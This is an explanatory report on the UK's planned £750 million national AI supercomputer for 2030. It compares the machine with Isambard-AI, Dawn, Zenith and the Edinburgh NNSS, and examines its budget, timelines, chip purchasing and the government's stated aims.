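# The UK national AI supercomputer planned for 2030

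## The planned machine and the terms needed to follow it

The United Kingdom plans to open a £750 million national supercomputer for artificial intelligence in 2030. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced it at London Tech Week on 8 June 2026 as the largest item in a £1.1 billion plan to support British makers of AI chips. Researchers, start-ups and public services will use it, and £400 million of the money will go on new kinds of chip, according to that day's government press release, *A decisive shift to power British AI*. A first part should open in early 2028 and the full service in the financial year 2029/30, according to *Expression of Interest* (2026), a call by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for organisations willing to house the computer. The computer has no official name yet, so this report calls it "the 2030 machine" to distinguish it from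 a second £750 million supercomputer being built outside Edinburgh.

### Chips and the two kinds of AI work

An ordinary processor carries out varied instructions, a few at a time. An accelerator is a chip for a narrower job, doing thousands of multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up nearly all the work of a neural network. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which chipmakers first developed to draw images for video games. In its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), the UK government bets that the market is moving from general-purpose chips such as GPUs to more specialised ones.

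Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. The computer runs the model on a batch of data, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Thousands of accelerators can share one training run, but they have to exchange their adjustments constantly, so the network between the chips matters nearly as much as the chips. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question, read a scan or write code. The parameters no longer change, a handful of chips can often serve a request, and users mainly notice the delay. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), an account of the University of Bristol's supercomputer of that name, also distinguishes their storage needs. Training needs to read datasets and save progress quickly, while inference needs many quick reads in parallel.

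The design of the 2030 machine favours inference. DSIT wants a core of established accelerators surrounded by modules of inference chips. This makes it a heterogeneous system, which combines several kinds of chip and sends each task to the kind that suits it. The government undertook to buy some of the chips through an advance market commitment (AMC), a binding promise to buy a product that is not yet on sale if it meets an agreed specification. Three British companies won the first contracts, worth £146.8 million, according to *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which has taken over the programme from DSIT.

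### Speed, precision and power

Engineers rate accelerators in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with some significant digits and an exponent that places the point. The number of bits determines how many digits it can hold. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, while an 8-bit number carries roughly one and can take at most 256 different values.

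Neural networks work well with such coarse numbers because their outputs come from very long sums in which small rounding errors largely cancel. A climate simulation usually needs more digits because it computes each step from the previous one. Short numbers need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory, so the same chip can do far more operations per second with them.

An exaFLOPS is a billion billion (10<sup>18</sup>) operations per second. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) put the capacity of the country's public AI computers at the time at 21 "AI exaFLOPS". It compared one second of their work to a billion people each doing one calculation a second for about 665 years. The roadmap does not state a precision, but 21 exaFLOPS is Isambard-AI's rating in 8-bit arithmetic, so the figure almost certainly counts 8-bit operations.

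This report also uses Isambard-AI as a worked example. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues report that it has 5,448 Nvidia accelerators, performs just over 21 exaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and about 0.25 exaFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, and draws under 5 megawatts (MW). Dividing the performance and power figures by 5,448 gives one chip's share, and multiplying that share by 1,000 gives the figures for a small cluster of the same design.

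| | 5,448 chips | One chip | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 21 exaFLOPS | 0.0039 exaFLOPS | 3.9 exaFLOPS |
| 64-bit speed | 0.25 exaFLOPS | 0.000046 exaFLOPS | 0.046 exaFLOPS |
| Power, at most | 5 MW | 0.92 kilowatts | 0.92 MW |

The power figure for one chip includes its share of the power used by the rest of the system. The two speeds differ by a factor of 84 on identical hardware, so an exaFLOPS figure means little unless the precision is known. Both speeds are ratings, and real programs run slower because they spend part of their time waiting for memory or for other chips.

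Operators describe data centres in megawatts because electricity often limits how many chips a site can hold. A megawatt is also the same unit for every generation of chip, whereas exaFLOPS per pound or per square metre change between generations. At Bristol, for example, the university proposed a machine of 3,000 accelerators in July 2023. DSIT then asked for the largest system that the site's 5 MW supply could run, and the suppliers, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Nvidia, fitted 5,448 accelerators within that limit.

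Some of a site's electricity goes to cooling and electrical losses instead of the computers. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total consumption divided by that of the computing equipment. Bristol's target was less than 1.1, or under 100 watts of overhead for each kilowatt of computing. DSIT expects the 2030 machine to need 20 to 30 MW eventually, four to six times Bristol's limit. Speed should increase by a larger factor than power, because the chips will be several years newer.

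### The AI Research Resource and the hyperscalers

The 2030 machine will belong to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the programme through which the government gives researchers, small firms and public bodies free time on public AI computers. Its current machines are Isambard-AI at Bristol and Zenith at Cambridge, according to the government's official programme page, *AI Research Resource*. The two universities run the programme in partnership with the government and the suppliers AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia.

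UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the state's main research funder) accepts applications through the general route, called Gateway, from registered businesses of any size, charities, universities, research institutes and NHS bodies, among others. Universities have been the heaviest users so far. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports 414 projects from 43 universities, citing an official evaluation by the consultants London Economics. The government also keeps some time for its own priorities. In the roadmap, it guaranteed access for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. DSIT intends to keep control of who may use the 2030 machine, whichever organisation hosts it.

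Successful applicants receive computing time measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is the use of one accelerator for one hour. Gateway offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours within three months, enough to keep four or five accelerators running continuously. UKRI guidance (2025) allows small and medium-sized firms to request up to 20,000 through a separate route. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, but no funding, for projects of six or twelve months. Spread over a year, the largest award would keep 160 accelerators running continuously, about 3 per cent of the machine.

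A newer chip can do more work in an hour than an older one, so a figure in GPU-hours needs to specify the chip. Salmon notes that when the consultancy Technopolis estimated British demand for AI computing, it converted all of it into hours on Nvidia's H100. Isambard-AI's accelerators are from the same generation as the H100.

Researchers who cannot get time on public machines, or cannot wait for it, rent computing from commercial providers. The largest providers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run data centres at very large scale. Their customers pay by the hour and do not need a panel's approval. In its roadmap, the UK government put the hyperscalers' spending commitments for 2025 alone at more than $300 billion, compared with a total budget of about $1 billion for the 2030 machine.

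Ministers give dependence on foreign suppliers as one reason to build at home, and they usually call the alternative "sovereign" compute. Sovereign compute is capacity that a state can rely on without another country's permission. The term needs care because a computer can be in Britain and have a British operator but still contain American chips or run American models. Isambard-AI, for example, is sovereign in its site and operator but depends on Nvidia for its accelerators.

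### The other £750 million supercomputer

The machine under construction near Edinburgh is the Next National Supercomputing Service (NNSS). EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, will run it as the successor to ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer. Its main work will be modelling and simulation, including extreme weather, aircraft engineering and the behaviour of drugs. Engineers build such machines around high-precision arithmetic, so comparing headline speeds can be misleading. EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) promises at least one exaFLOPS, or a billion billion calculations per second, while Isambard-AI's headline figure is 21 exaFLOPS. However, simulation centres usually count 64-bit operations, and on that count Isambard-AI reaches about a quarter of an exaFLOPS, so the Edinburgh machine would be about four times as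 fast.

The procurement notice on Find a Tender (2025), the government's contracts site, lists AI among the NNSS's uses alongside modelling and simulation, so the division of labour is not strict. EPCC's director argued in an article for Universities Scotland, the body that represents Scottish universities, that a simulation machine is still needed as AI grows. An AI model can produce results that resemble a simulation's, but it needs new, physically correct data from simulations to capture behaviour absent from its training data.

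The UK government mentions both projects in its press release of 8 June 2026, and the wording shows that they are separate. The 2030 machine's £750 million is part of the £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, while the government describes the Edinburgh tender as "in addition to" that plan. In the notes, it calls the NNSS a "complementary system" to AIRR, whereas the 2030 machine is to become part of AIRR.

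The two machines are also funded separately. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, had confirmed the Edinburgh money a year earlier, in June 2025. According to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*, it was in addition to £1 billion for AI computing. The two budgets also cover different things. DSIT's £750 million is for building the system, and funding for running costs may follow, while EPCC's *Next National Supercomputing Service* includes power and operating staff in the Edinburgh sum.

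| | The 2030 machine | The NNSS |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | June 2026 | June 2025 |
| Budget | £750 million for the build | Up to £750 million, including power and staff |
| Main work | AI, especially inference | Modelling and simulation, with some AI |
| Host | Not chosen when DSIT issued its call in July 2026 | EPCC, University of Edinburgh |
| Timetable | First phase early 2028, full service 2029/30 | Building complete in autumn 2027 |

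Some reporters confused the mixed-chip machine with the NNSS. Blackman's *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, published on the trade site RCR Wireless on 9 June, said that the mixed-chip machine would open at the University of Edinburgh by 2030 and that its tender was about to begin, but that tender was for the NNSS. *UK To Spend US$1 Bln On Developing National Supercomputer With AI* (2026), which the Malaysian news agency Bernama carried from Russia's Sputnik/RIA Novosti, brought the same mistake to a wider audience. It attributed the Edinburgh location to the British government's statement, which contains no such claim. Reuters reported the plan correctly on the day of the announcement. Its story, *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (Sandle, Tabahriti and Young, 2026), gave the price, the date and the mixed chips, and named no site.

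The two projects are easy to confuse because both involve £750m, one press release covers both, and the government has called the Edinburgh machine the "national supercomputer" and the other the "national AI supercomputer". Andy Hazell, who works at Bristol's supercomputing centre, distinguishes them in *UK Sovereign AI* (2026) by calling the Edinburgh money "a second, separate £750m". The projects are also at different stages. Builders in Edinburgh had completed the frame of the NNSS's building by 22 September 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). Six weeks earlier, DSIT was still collecting offers to host the 2030 machine.

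## Britain's public AI computers from 2023 to spring 2026

Before 2023 Britain had no large public computer designed for AI. Its biggest GPU systems each had a few hundred older-generation chips, according to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues. In spring 2023 *The Future of Compute*, a report on the country's computing needs, concluded that this shortage was holding back AI research and the use of AI in other sciences, and recommended a dedicated AI Research Resource (AIRR). The government had set aside £900 million that March to expand British supercomputing, and the AIRR's first two machines, Isambard-AI at Bristol and Dawn at Cambridge, followed.

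### Isambard-AI and Dawn

At the start of July 2023, officials asked supercomputing centres whether any of them could provide space, power and support for a large AI machine within twelve months. Bristol could, largely by luck, because it was already buying a smaller conventional supercomputer, Isambard 3, and had chosen a car park at the National Composites Centre, on a science park at the edge of the city, as its site. The site already had a 5 MW power supply, and planning permission there took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre.

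DSIT held its first call with the university on 18 August, and the government announced the award on 13 September. HPE won the contract in mid-October. The team chose a modular data centre to avoid putting up a conventional building. Modular data centres arrive by lorry in sections, with their own power and cooling equipment. The first module reached Bristol on 11 March 2024, and workers assembled it in 24 hours. By 26 March the first 168 accelerators were running, just over six months after the award.

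The other 5,280 took much longer. When the University of Bristol won the project, it expected the machine to open in 2024. In April 2024, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues still expected full production by December. The main system was installed only in early 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, launched it in July 2025, and general users gained access in August, 23 months after the award.

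That was later than the project had planned but still fast for a machine of this size, which the university says typically takes three to five years from funding to deployment. London Economics, in its evaluation of AIRR, called the speed of the set-up "remarkable", as Salmon reports. The university was judging its own work and the government paid for the evaluation, but the dates support both assessments. It is less clear whether another site could match that speed, because Bristol started with a power supply, a plot of land and a team already installing a similar module next door.

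Isambard-AI cost £225 million, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025). McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give a compatible figure of over £200 million for the hardware, the data centre and its power and cooling plant. Running costs, mostly electricity, bring their total to more than £300 million over an expected life of five or six years. A buyer should therefore expect running costs to add perhaps half as much again to the construction budget.

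Dawn is smaller and came first. Dell and Intel supplied its 1,024 Intel Data Centre GPU Max 1550 accelerators, and Cambridge installed the machine in 2023. The *Dawn* entry in TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists a theoretical peak of 53.85 petaFLOPS (thousandths of an exaFLOPS) in 64-bit arithmetic. On the ranking's standard test, which solves a very large set of equations, Dawn reached 19.46 petaFLOPS, or 36 per cent of that peak.

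Dawn's 8-bit rating can be estimated at roughly 2 AI exaFLOPS. The University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* gives a combined 23 for Dawn and Isambard-AI, and Isambard-AI accounts for 21 of that. Salmon gives £250 million for the first stage of AIRR, so Dawn's share was about £25 million if that sum and Isambard-AI's £225 million cover the same kinds of cost.

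Researchers could not use the hardware freely as soon as it was installed. In April 2024 McIntosh-Smith and colleagues described Dawn as online but not yet in production. AIRR formally opened only in July 2025, though some researchers had early access before then. By January 2026 Dawn had supported more than 350 projects, according to the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026).

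Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th on the TOP500 list and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. If Isambard-AI lasts five or six years from its launch, it will retire in 2030 or 2031, so the 2030 machine may soon have to replace existing capacity as well as add to it.

### The 2024 cut

The Conservative government had also planned a much larger machine for general science. In October 2023 it chose Edinburgh as the site of an exascale supercomputer, which reaches at least one exaFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic. Labour won the general election in July 2024 and the following month shelved £1.3 billion of the Conservatives' computing plans, made up of £800 million for the Edinburgh machine and £500 million for a further expansion of AIRR. Work on Isambard-AI and Dawn continued.

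Labour then said the Conservatives had promised the Edinburgh machine without allocating money for it. The Conservatives disputed this, and the argument lasted for months. UKRI, which was preparing the case for large computers, had written that any project it selected would need identified funding and government approval before it could proceed. This fits Labour's account better, but does not show what the Treasury had agreed. In September 2024 UKRI said the exascale project was "paused, not cancelled".

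The pause lasted ten months and ended any chance of meeting UKRI's ambition to put Britain on the path to exascale computing by the mid-2020s. The lost £500 million probably mattered more to AI researchers, because it would have paid for the next stage of AIRR while Bristol was still finishing the first.

### The twentyfold target

The technology investor Matt Clifford, an outside adviser, wrote Labour's own plan for public computing. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on 13 January 2025, called for Britain to expand its sovereign computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Ministers accepted the recommendation the same day in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* response. They also promised to start work on a new supercomputing facility that would double AIRR's capacity.

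The funding and the starting point became clear only that summer. In June 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced an extra £1 billion for AI computing at London Tech Week, and Reeves confirmed the separate sum for Edinburgh a few days later. In July the government published the Compute Roadmap, which gave figures for the target, with AIRR growing from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030.

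Using 2025 rather than 2024 as the baseline made the target far more demanding. Isambard-AI's main system was not yet running when ministers accepted the recommendation in January 2025. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) infographic gives national AI capacity as 2 exaFLOPS in 2024, and twenty times that would have been only 40. The official 2025 baseline of 21 exaFLOPS seems to leave out Dawn, since 21 is Isambard-AI's rating alone, but including Dawn would raise the 2030 figure only from 420 to about 460.

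The target covers only AIRR, not the NNSS at Edinburgh or the commercial data centres that the government hopes to attract to its "AI Growth Zones", where it helps developers obtain power and planning permission. It does not require the state to own all the computers. In the roadmap, the government proposed a "blended model" of purpose-built supercomputers for training and rented cloud capacity for inference and sudden peaks in demand. It also wanted private partners to help design, build and possibly operate new machines. Some of the 420 exaFLOPS could therefore be cloud capacity, although the government wants AIRR's computers to be in Britain.

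Because the roadmap states no precision, the number of chips needed to reach 420 exaFLOPS depends heavily on how officials count:

| Chip and arithmetic | Rating per chip | Chips needed for 420 exaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI's Nvidia chip, 8-bit | 3.9 petaFLOPS | 109,000 |
| AMD MI355X, 8-bit | 10.1 petaFLOPS | 42,000 |
| AMD MI355X, 4-bit | 20.3 petaFLOPS | 21,000 |

The AMD ratings come from TechRadar's *AMD sheds more light on 128 GPU MI355X DLC rack*, which gives 80.5 petaFLOPS for eight chips in 8-bit arithmetic and 2.6 exaFLOPS for 128 chips in 4-bit. The change from the first row to the second is real progress, because the newer chip does more of the same work. The third row has half as many chips as the second, but they are no faster at 8-bit work. Four-bit numbers suit some inference but are too coarse for many other uses. A government that switched to them could still meet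 its target with half the hardware.

The roadmap scheduled most of the AI computing money for later years, with about £250 million in the phase that began in 2025 and about £750 million for further expansion in the phase labelled 2027. Annual investment was due to pass £300 million in 2029. The £750 million equals the budget of the 2030 machine, which suggests that the June 2026 announcement assigned money already in the plan to a specific machine.

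The roadmap described other public research computers as routinely oversubscribed and mostly within 18 months of the end of their lives. Some researchers had scaled back their ambitions in response. Ministers also reserved part of AIRR's future capacity for new kinds of chip, a year before they announced the mixed-chip design of the 2030 machine.

### Zenith, and progress towards 420 exaFLOPS

The first addition after the roadmap was at Cambridge. On 26 January 2026 the government announced £36 million to increase AIRR's capacity there sixfold "by spring 2026". According to *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*, in the student newspaper *Varsity*, £16 million came from DSIT and £20 million from UKRI. The money funded Zenith, which Dell built with AMD's MI355X accelerators. AIRR has now bought from all three main American GPU makers, Nvidia, Intel and AMD, so a shortage or price rise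 at one of them should affect it less.

The university launched Zenith in June 2026. According to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, the machine entered "Early Access" in August, the stage at which selected users try a service before it opens fully. Zenith's chips come from a different supplier than Nvidia, but programs written for Nvidia chips in PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for neural networks, generally run unchanged, according to the guide. However, a standard PyTorch tool for starting large training jobs does not yet work across several of Zenith's nodes, the boxes that each hold eight accelerators, so users have to launch such jobs in other ways.

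Zenith's size has to be worked out from its TOP500 entry, which lists 156,672 cores. This total includes both processor cores and the compute units inside each accelerator. Each Zenith node has 128 processor cores and eight AMD accelerators with 256 compute units each, for a total of 2,176 cores. Dividing 156,672 by 2,176 gives exactly 72 nodes, or 576 accelerators. At TechRadar's rating of 80.5 petaFLOPS per node, the 72 nodes provide about 5.8 exaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic.

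| | Isambard-AI | Dawn | Zenith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 1,024 Intel Max 1550 | 576 AMD MI355X (estimate) |
| Peak, 8-bit | 21 exaFLOPS | About 2 exaFLOPS (estimate) | About 5.8 exaFLOPS (estimate) |
| Peak, 64-bit | Over 250 petaFLOPS | 54 petaFLOPS | 46 petaFLOPS |
| Power | Under 5 MW | At least 0.6 MW (estimate) | At least 0.8 MW (estimate) |
| Cost to build | £225 million | About £25 million (estimate) | £36 million |

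The power estimates for the Cambridge machines are the number of accelerators multiplied by the maker's maximum rating for each, 600 watts for Intel's chip and 1,400 watts for AMD's. They leave out processors, networks and cooling, so the true figures are higher.

These numbers do not support the promised sixfold increase, at least on the measure the government uses for its national target. Zenith's 8-bit rating is about three times Dawn's, and the two together are rated at about four times Dawn alone. On the 64-bit test, Zenith reached 34.77 petaFLOPS, 1.8 times Dawn's result. National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* also attributes the sixfold claim to the companies. They may have had particular AI programs in mind, or the TOP500 entry may cover only part of the machine.

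Zenith brings AIRR to about 27 exaFLOPS, or 29 with Dawn, which is 6 or 7 per cent of the 2030 target. Even if Zenith is six times as powerful as Dawn on the official measure, the total without Dawn would be about 33 exaFLOPS, or 8 per cent. AIRR's true total could also be lower, because it shares Zenith with a second UKRI programme, the National Compute Resource, which paid for part of the machine. In January 2025 ministers promised a machine that would double AIRR's capacity, but none has opened yet. The government has since signed the first chip contracts for the 2030 machine, but those chips are not yet running.

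Prices will have to fall to less than half of Zenith's for the budget to cover the rest. The roadmap included a little over £1 billion for about 400 additional exaFLOPS, or £2.5 million per exaFLOPS. Isambard-AI cost about £11 million per exaFLOPS, including its data centre, and Zenith about £6 million. The improvement between those two machines makes the required fall plausible by 2030, and measuring performance in 4-bit arithmetic would produce most of it, though that part would be only nominal.

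### Edinburgh's second attempt

The government announced in June 2025 that it was reviving the Edinburgh project, and left DSIT and UKRI to find a size for the machine that would give value for money and suit its different users. The University of Edinburgh's *‘Step-change’ for UK’s digital horsepower* describes a planned machine 50 times as powerful as ARCHER2. In the roadmap, ministers expected it to rank among the five fastest supercomputers of 2025 and to come online in early 2027.

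Mark Parsons, the director of EPCC, now expects the service to start in the first quarter of 2028, about a year late. He writes in the centre's autumn newsletter (EPCC, 2026) that the procurement began at the end of July 2026 and that he expects to announce the winner in early 2027. The design will depend on the winning bid, but he expects a large GPU-based system similar to those that EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, is installing.

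The site is less of a concern than the project's schedule. Edinburgh has had a 30-megavolt-ampere power supply, enough for roughly 30 MW, since December 2020. Builders are extending an existing computer room from 6 MW to 30 MW, of which 24 MW will go to the supercomputer, and Parsons reports that this work is on schedule. About 70 per cent of the building will house cooling and electrical equipment.

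Parsons is disappointed that Britain did not move faster, but he sees one benefit in the delay, which is that scientists have had time to adapt many widely used simulation programs to GPUs. Several important ones should therefore work from the first day. Researchers with less common programs still have much to do.

The delay immediately harms researchers who depend on simulation. UKRI decided to close ARCHER2 in November 2026, which leaves Britain without a national supercomputer of this kind for 13 to 16 months even if the new service starts on time. Parsons calls the decision inexplicable. Smaller public systems, including Edinburgh's Cirrus, which is receiving a £19.5 million expansion, can absorb some of the work.

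### How long the machines took

The dates of these projects are the best available guide to how quickly the British state can provide large computers:

| Project | Announced | First target date | Actual or current date | Time from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | September 2023 | 2024 | General use in August 2025 | 23 months |
| Dawn | 2023 | 2024 | AIRR opened in July 2025 | At least 18 months, counted from installation |
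| Zenith | January 2026 | Spring 2026 | Early access in August 2026 | 7 months to early access |
| Edinburgh exascale machine | October 2023 | Mid-2020s | Shelved in August 2024 | Never built |
| NNSS | June 2025 | Early 2027 | First quarter of 2028 (expected) | 31 to 33 months |

Zenith's seven-month figure understates how long the project took. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith* launch notice describes 18 months of work before the June event, so the project began around the end of 2024, a year before the public heard about it. Early access came about 20 months after that start, close to the time Bristol needed for a machine almost ten times as large. Edinburgh's figure would also rise, to more than four years, if counted from the Conservatives' announcement in 2023.

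All the projects that survived missed their original target dates. Bristol was at least eight months late, Cambridge was a few months late for its spring target, and Edinburgh will be about a year late. Setting up the machine often takes less time than the steps before it. Bristol's engineers got a complete module running in two weeks, but Edinburgh's procurement alone is due to take at least five months, and it began more than a year after ministers approved the money.

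The 2030 machine is closer in size to Edinburgh's than to Bristol's, since it and Edinburgh's both need more than 20 MW. A project that began in June 2026 and took as long as the NNSS would open in the first quarter of 2029, slightly before the planned full service in 2029/30. The first phase is due in early 2028, 19 to 21 months after the announcement. Bristol took longer than that, even though it already had a site and a power supply. But Bristol had its first 168 accelerators running within seven months, so the early-2028 date is much more credible for a small initial system than for a large share of the final machine.

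## Money, uses and reasons in the June 2026 announcement

The government presented the 2030 machine largely as a way to help British chip firms. In *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*, given on 8 June, Starmer (2026) promised to spend about £400 million on specialist AI chips, which he called a "generational opportunity" for start-ups. He did not mention the supercomputer that would house them. The government published the details the same day in the AI Hardware Plan, which also covers research grants, training and investment in companies.

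### New and old money

The UK government values the plan at over £1.1 billion of "public and private investment". Kendall, in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, described the same sum a day later as government support, and the figures fit her description better. Five public commitments add up to £1,118 million before any private money:

| Commitment | Amount | New in June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
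| The 2030 machine | £750 million | Probably not |
| Stake in a chip investment fund | Up to £150 million | Yes |
| Chip design, prototypes and testing | £120 million | Apparently |
| Skills | £80 million | £45 million of it |
| Hardware security research | £18 million | Yes |

The £750 million for the supercomputer appears to be part of the over £1 billion that the UK government had already promised AIRR, although the press release headed this item, its largest, "New £750 million for a national AI supercomputer". The government made that promise in the Compute Roadmap, and DSIT (2026) repeated the figure in January. The Hardware Plan still gives AIRR's total as over £1 billion. An additional £750 million would have raised it to at least £1.75 billion, and no minister announced such an increase. DSIT also described the £750 million as continuing the existing expansion programme in its July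 call for hosts.

The machine's design and the amount reserved for unproven chips were both new. Ministers raised their earlier advance market commitment from £100 million to £150 million and added £250 million for later purchases, apparently within the existing AIRR budget.

The skills money is also only partly new, at £45 million out of £80 million. The total consists of £48 million for bursaries, school outreach and teaching fellowships, £12 million for a doctoral training centre in chip design, and £20 million to support 500 more PhD students. The £120 million for innovation includes at least £20 million for the Scaling Inference Lab near Cambridge, where companies can test new chips on realistic work. ARIA, the state agency for high-risk research, had already put £50 million into the lab.

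If the £750 million is not new money, the plan contained about £333 million of new commitments. Almost half of that is the state-owned British Business Bank's stake in the investment fund, which the bank may recover if the companies the fund backs succeed. Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investment firm, will run the fund, and the bank's commitment depended on legal negotiations and checks on the deal. The £333 million excludes the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which buys stakes in British AI companies and dates from April.

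### What the £750 million covers

DSIT divides the construction budget into three parts. The advance market commitment for novel inference chips takes £150 million (20 per cent). A further £250 million (33 per cent) will buy other specialised hardware for the second phase. The remaining £350 million (47 per cent) has to cover hardware from established vendors, the data centre and its infrastructure.

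How that £350 million is divided will determine how many general-purpose accelerators researchers get. DSIT has not published a breakdown, and how it funds the data centre depends on the host. It asked interested organisations for itemised costs of land, power connections, transformers, cooling and construction. If a 30 MW site cost £5 million per megawatt, it would use £150 million and leave £200 million for established hardware. At £10 million per megawatt, only £50 million would remain. A host that already has a suitable building and power supply could therefore greatly increase the machine's general-purpose capacity.

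DSIT says it may allocate an additional budget, on top of the £750 million, for running costs and a possible quantum computing module, but it gives no amount for either. If the ratio of running costs to construction costs is the same as at Isambard-AI, running costs would be around £375 million over five or six years, though electricity prices and the supercomputer's final size could change that considerably.

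### Users and uses

The government named researchers, start-ups and public services as the users. DSIT expects them to train, test and deploy models, and emphasises large-scale inference and "agentic workflows". An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, for example by reading papers, writing analysis code, running it and deciding what to try next. The model runs again at each step, so one research task can need far more inference than a single chatbot answer.

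Science has the clearest programme behind it. In November 2025 the AI minister, Narayan, announced an AI for Science Strategy with up to £137 million of government support, beginning with research on new drugs and treatments (Narayan, 2025). The UK government has since offered time on Isambard-AI to projects in its priority areas, which include materials, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies. DSIT expects AIRR to supply the computing for the strategy but has not reserved a share of the 2030 machine for it.

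Start-ups also have a named programme. According to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), the fund received over 200 applications in three months for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI's 5,448 accelerators, running nonstop, could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year, so the requests would fill the entire machine for 17 months. Applicants may have asked for more than they need because the time is free, but the gap between requests and supply would be large even if many did. The government responded by doubling the AIRR time available to companies the fund supports.

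There is a programme to buy chips for large-scale inference, but no named research programme to use them. There is some evidence of demand. Hazell reports that the start-up Doubleword runs inference on Isambard-AI at 90 to 95 per cent below the cost of other leading providers, though AIRR's free machine time may explain part of that saving. DSIT also wants software that can coordinate the work of research agents across different chips, but it has not named a group of researchers or a project that will depend on it.

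Public services have the weakest connection to the supercomputer. NHS bodies can already apply for AIRR time. Sovereign AI has published procurement challenges in health and defence, but these invite companies to offer products and do not allocate computing time. The Hardware Plan includes a separate, multi-billion-pound National Cloud Infrastructure Programme, which seems better suited to AI that hospitals or government offices use every day. DSIT's own medical example is a development project in which the small company Astronomical AI used Isambard-AI to train and check models on CT scans for lung cancer diagnosis and radiotherapy planning.

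### Computing for researchers and a first customer for chip firms

The government wants the machine to give researchers computing time and British chip firms an early buyer. Both aims also serve its goal of reducing dependence on foreign suppliers.

New chip companies struggle to find a first large customer because buyers want proof that a chip works at scale, which is hard to provide until someone has bought it at scale. Kendall said the government would act as the "first customer" to break this deadlock. The government expects much of the eventual value to come from later sales to commercial data centres, so the companies' success depends on whether other buyers purchase their chips after the machine opens.

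The sums are small by industry standards. The Council for Science and Technology's *advice on building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025) estimates that a leading-edge chip costs $50 million to $100 million to design and about another $100 million to manufacture. At the exchange rate in the Reuters report by Sandle and colleagues, the £150 million commitment is worth about $200 million, roughly the cost of bringing one such chip to market. The commitment cannot pay for a national chip industry, but a guaranteed order could help companies raise private money. Two British developers of inference chips, Fractile and OLIX, had each raised $220 million in 2026 before the commitment was awarded.

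If the new chips work well, they serve both aims, because researchers get more inference for the money and manufacturers see how their chips handle varied, demanding work. The aims conflict if the chips arrive late or are hard to program, since researchers usually need dependable hardware that runs their existing software. More than half of the budget is for specialised chips, so if these chips failed, a large part of the machine would be affected.

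The government has limited this risk in two ways. Suppliers under the advance market commitment must outperform current state-of-the-art hardware, and Kendall said the further £250 million would come only after the most successful chips had reached the market. The first safeguard depends on the date of the comparison, since a chip that beats the best GPU of 2026 may be slower than an ordinary one in 2029. Fast chips also need good software. Zenith's users have had to work around software gaps even though its accelerators come from an established company, AMD.

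Researchers who train models can make little use of chips designed only for inference, so they will depend mainly on the established hardware. The £350 million for that hardware also has to cover the building. The government could reasonably defend this by pointing to the growth of inference and to Isambard-AI, which already serves training but may retire soon after the full service opens.

The state also has a financial interest in some possible suppliers. The UK government says Sovereign AI has bought equity in OLIX and invested in Callosum, a London start-up whose software runs AI models across different types of chip. It describes Callosum's expertise as suited to the kind of system planned for 2030. As a shareholder, the state gains when these companies win orders, even if a competitor's product would suit researchers better. Fixed technical specifications reduce this risk, and there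 is no evidence that the shareholdings have influenced a purchase, but they do strengthen the case for publishing test results.

### The $50 billion claim

Kendall said that the global market for AI chips would reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, and that a 5 per cent share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. She offered the $50 billion as a possibility, not a forecast. Both the size of the market and Britain's chance of winning such a share are uncertain.

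The Hardware Plan uses the $1 trillion figure differently, for the whole semiconductor industry in 2030, including chips for cars, phones and household goods. The Council for Science and Technology used the same forecast and expected AI chips to account for just over half of it. Five per cent of the AI share would be a little over $25 billion. Kendall's version requires the further assumption that the council's forecast growth of 30 per cent a year continues after 2030. A market of $500 billion would then pass $1 trillion in 2033.

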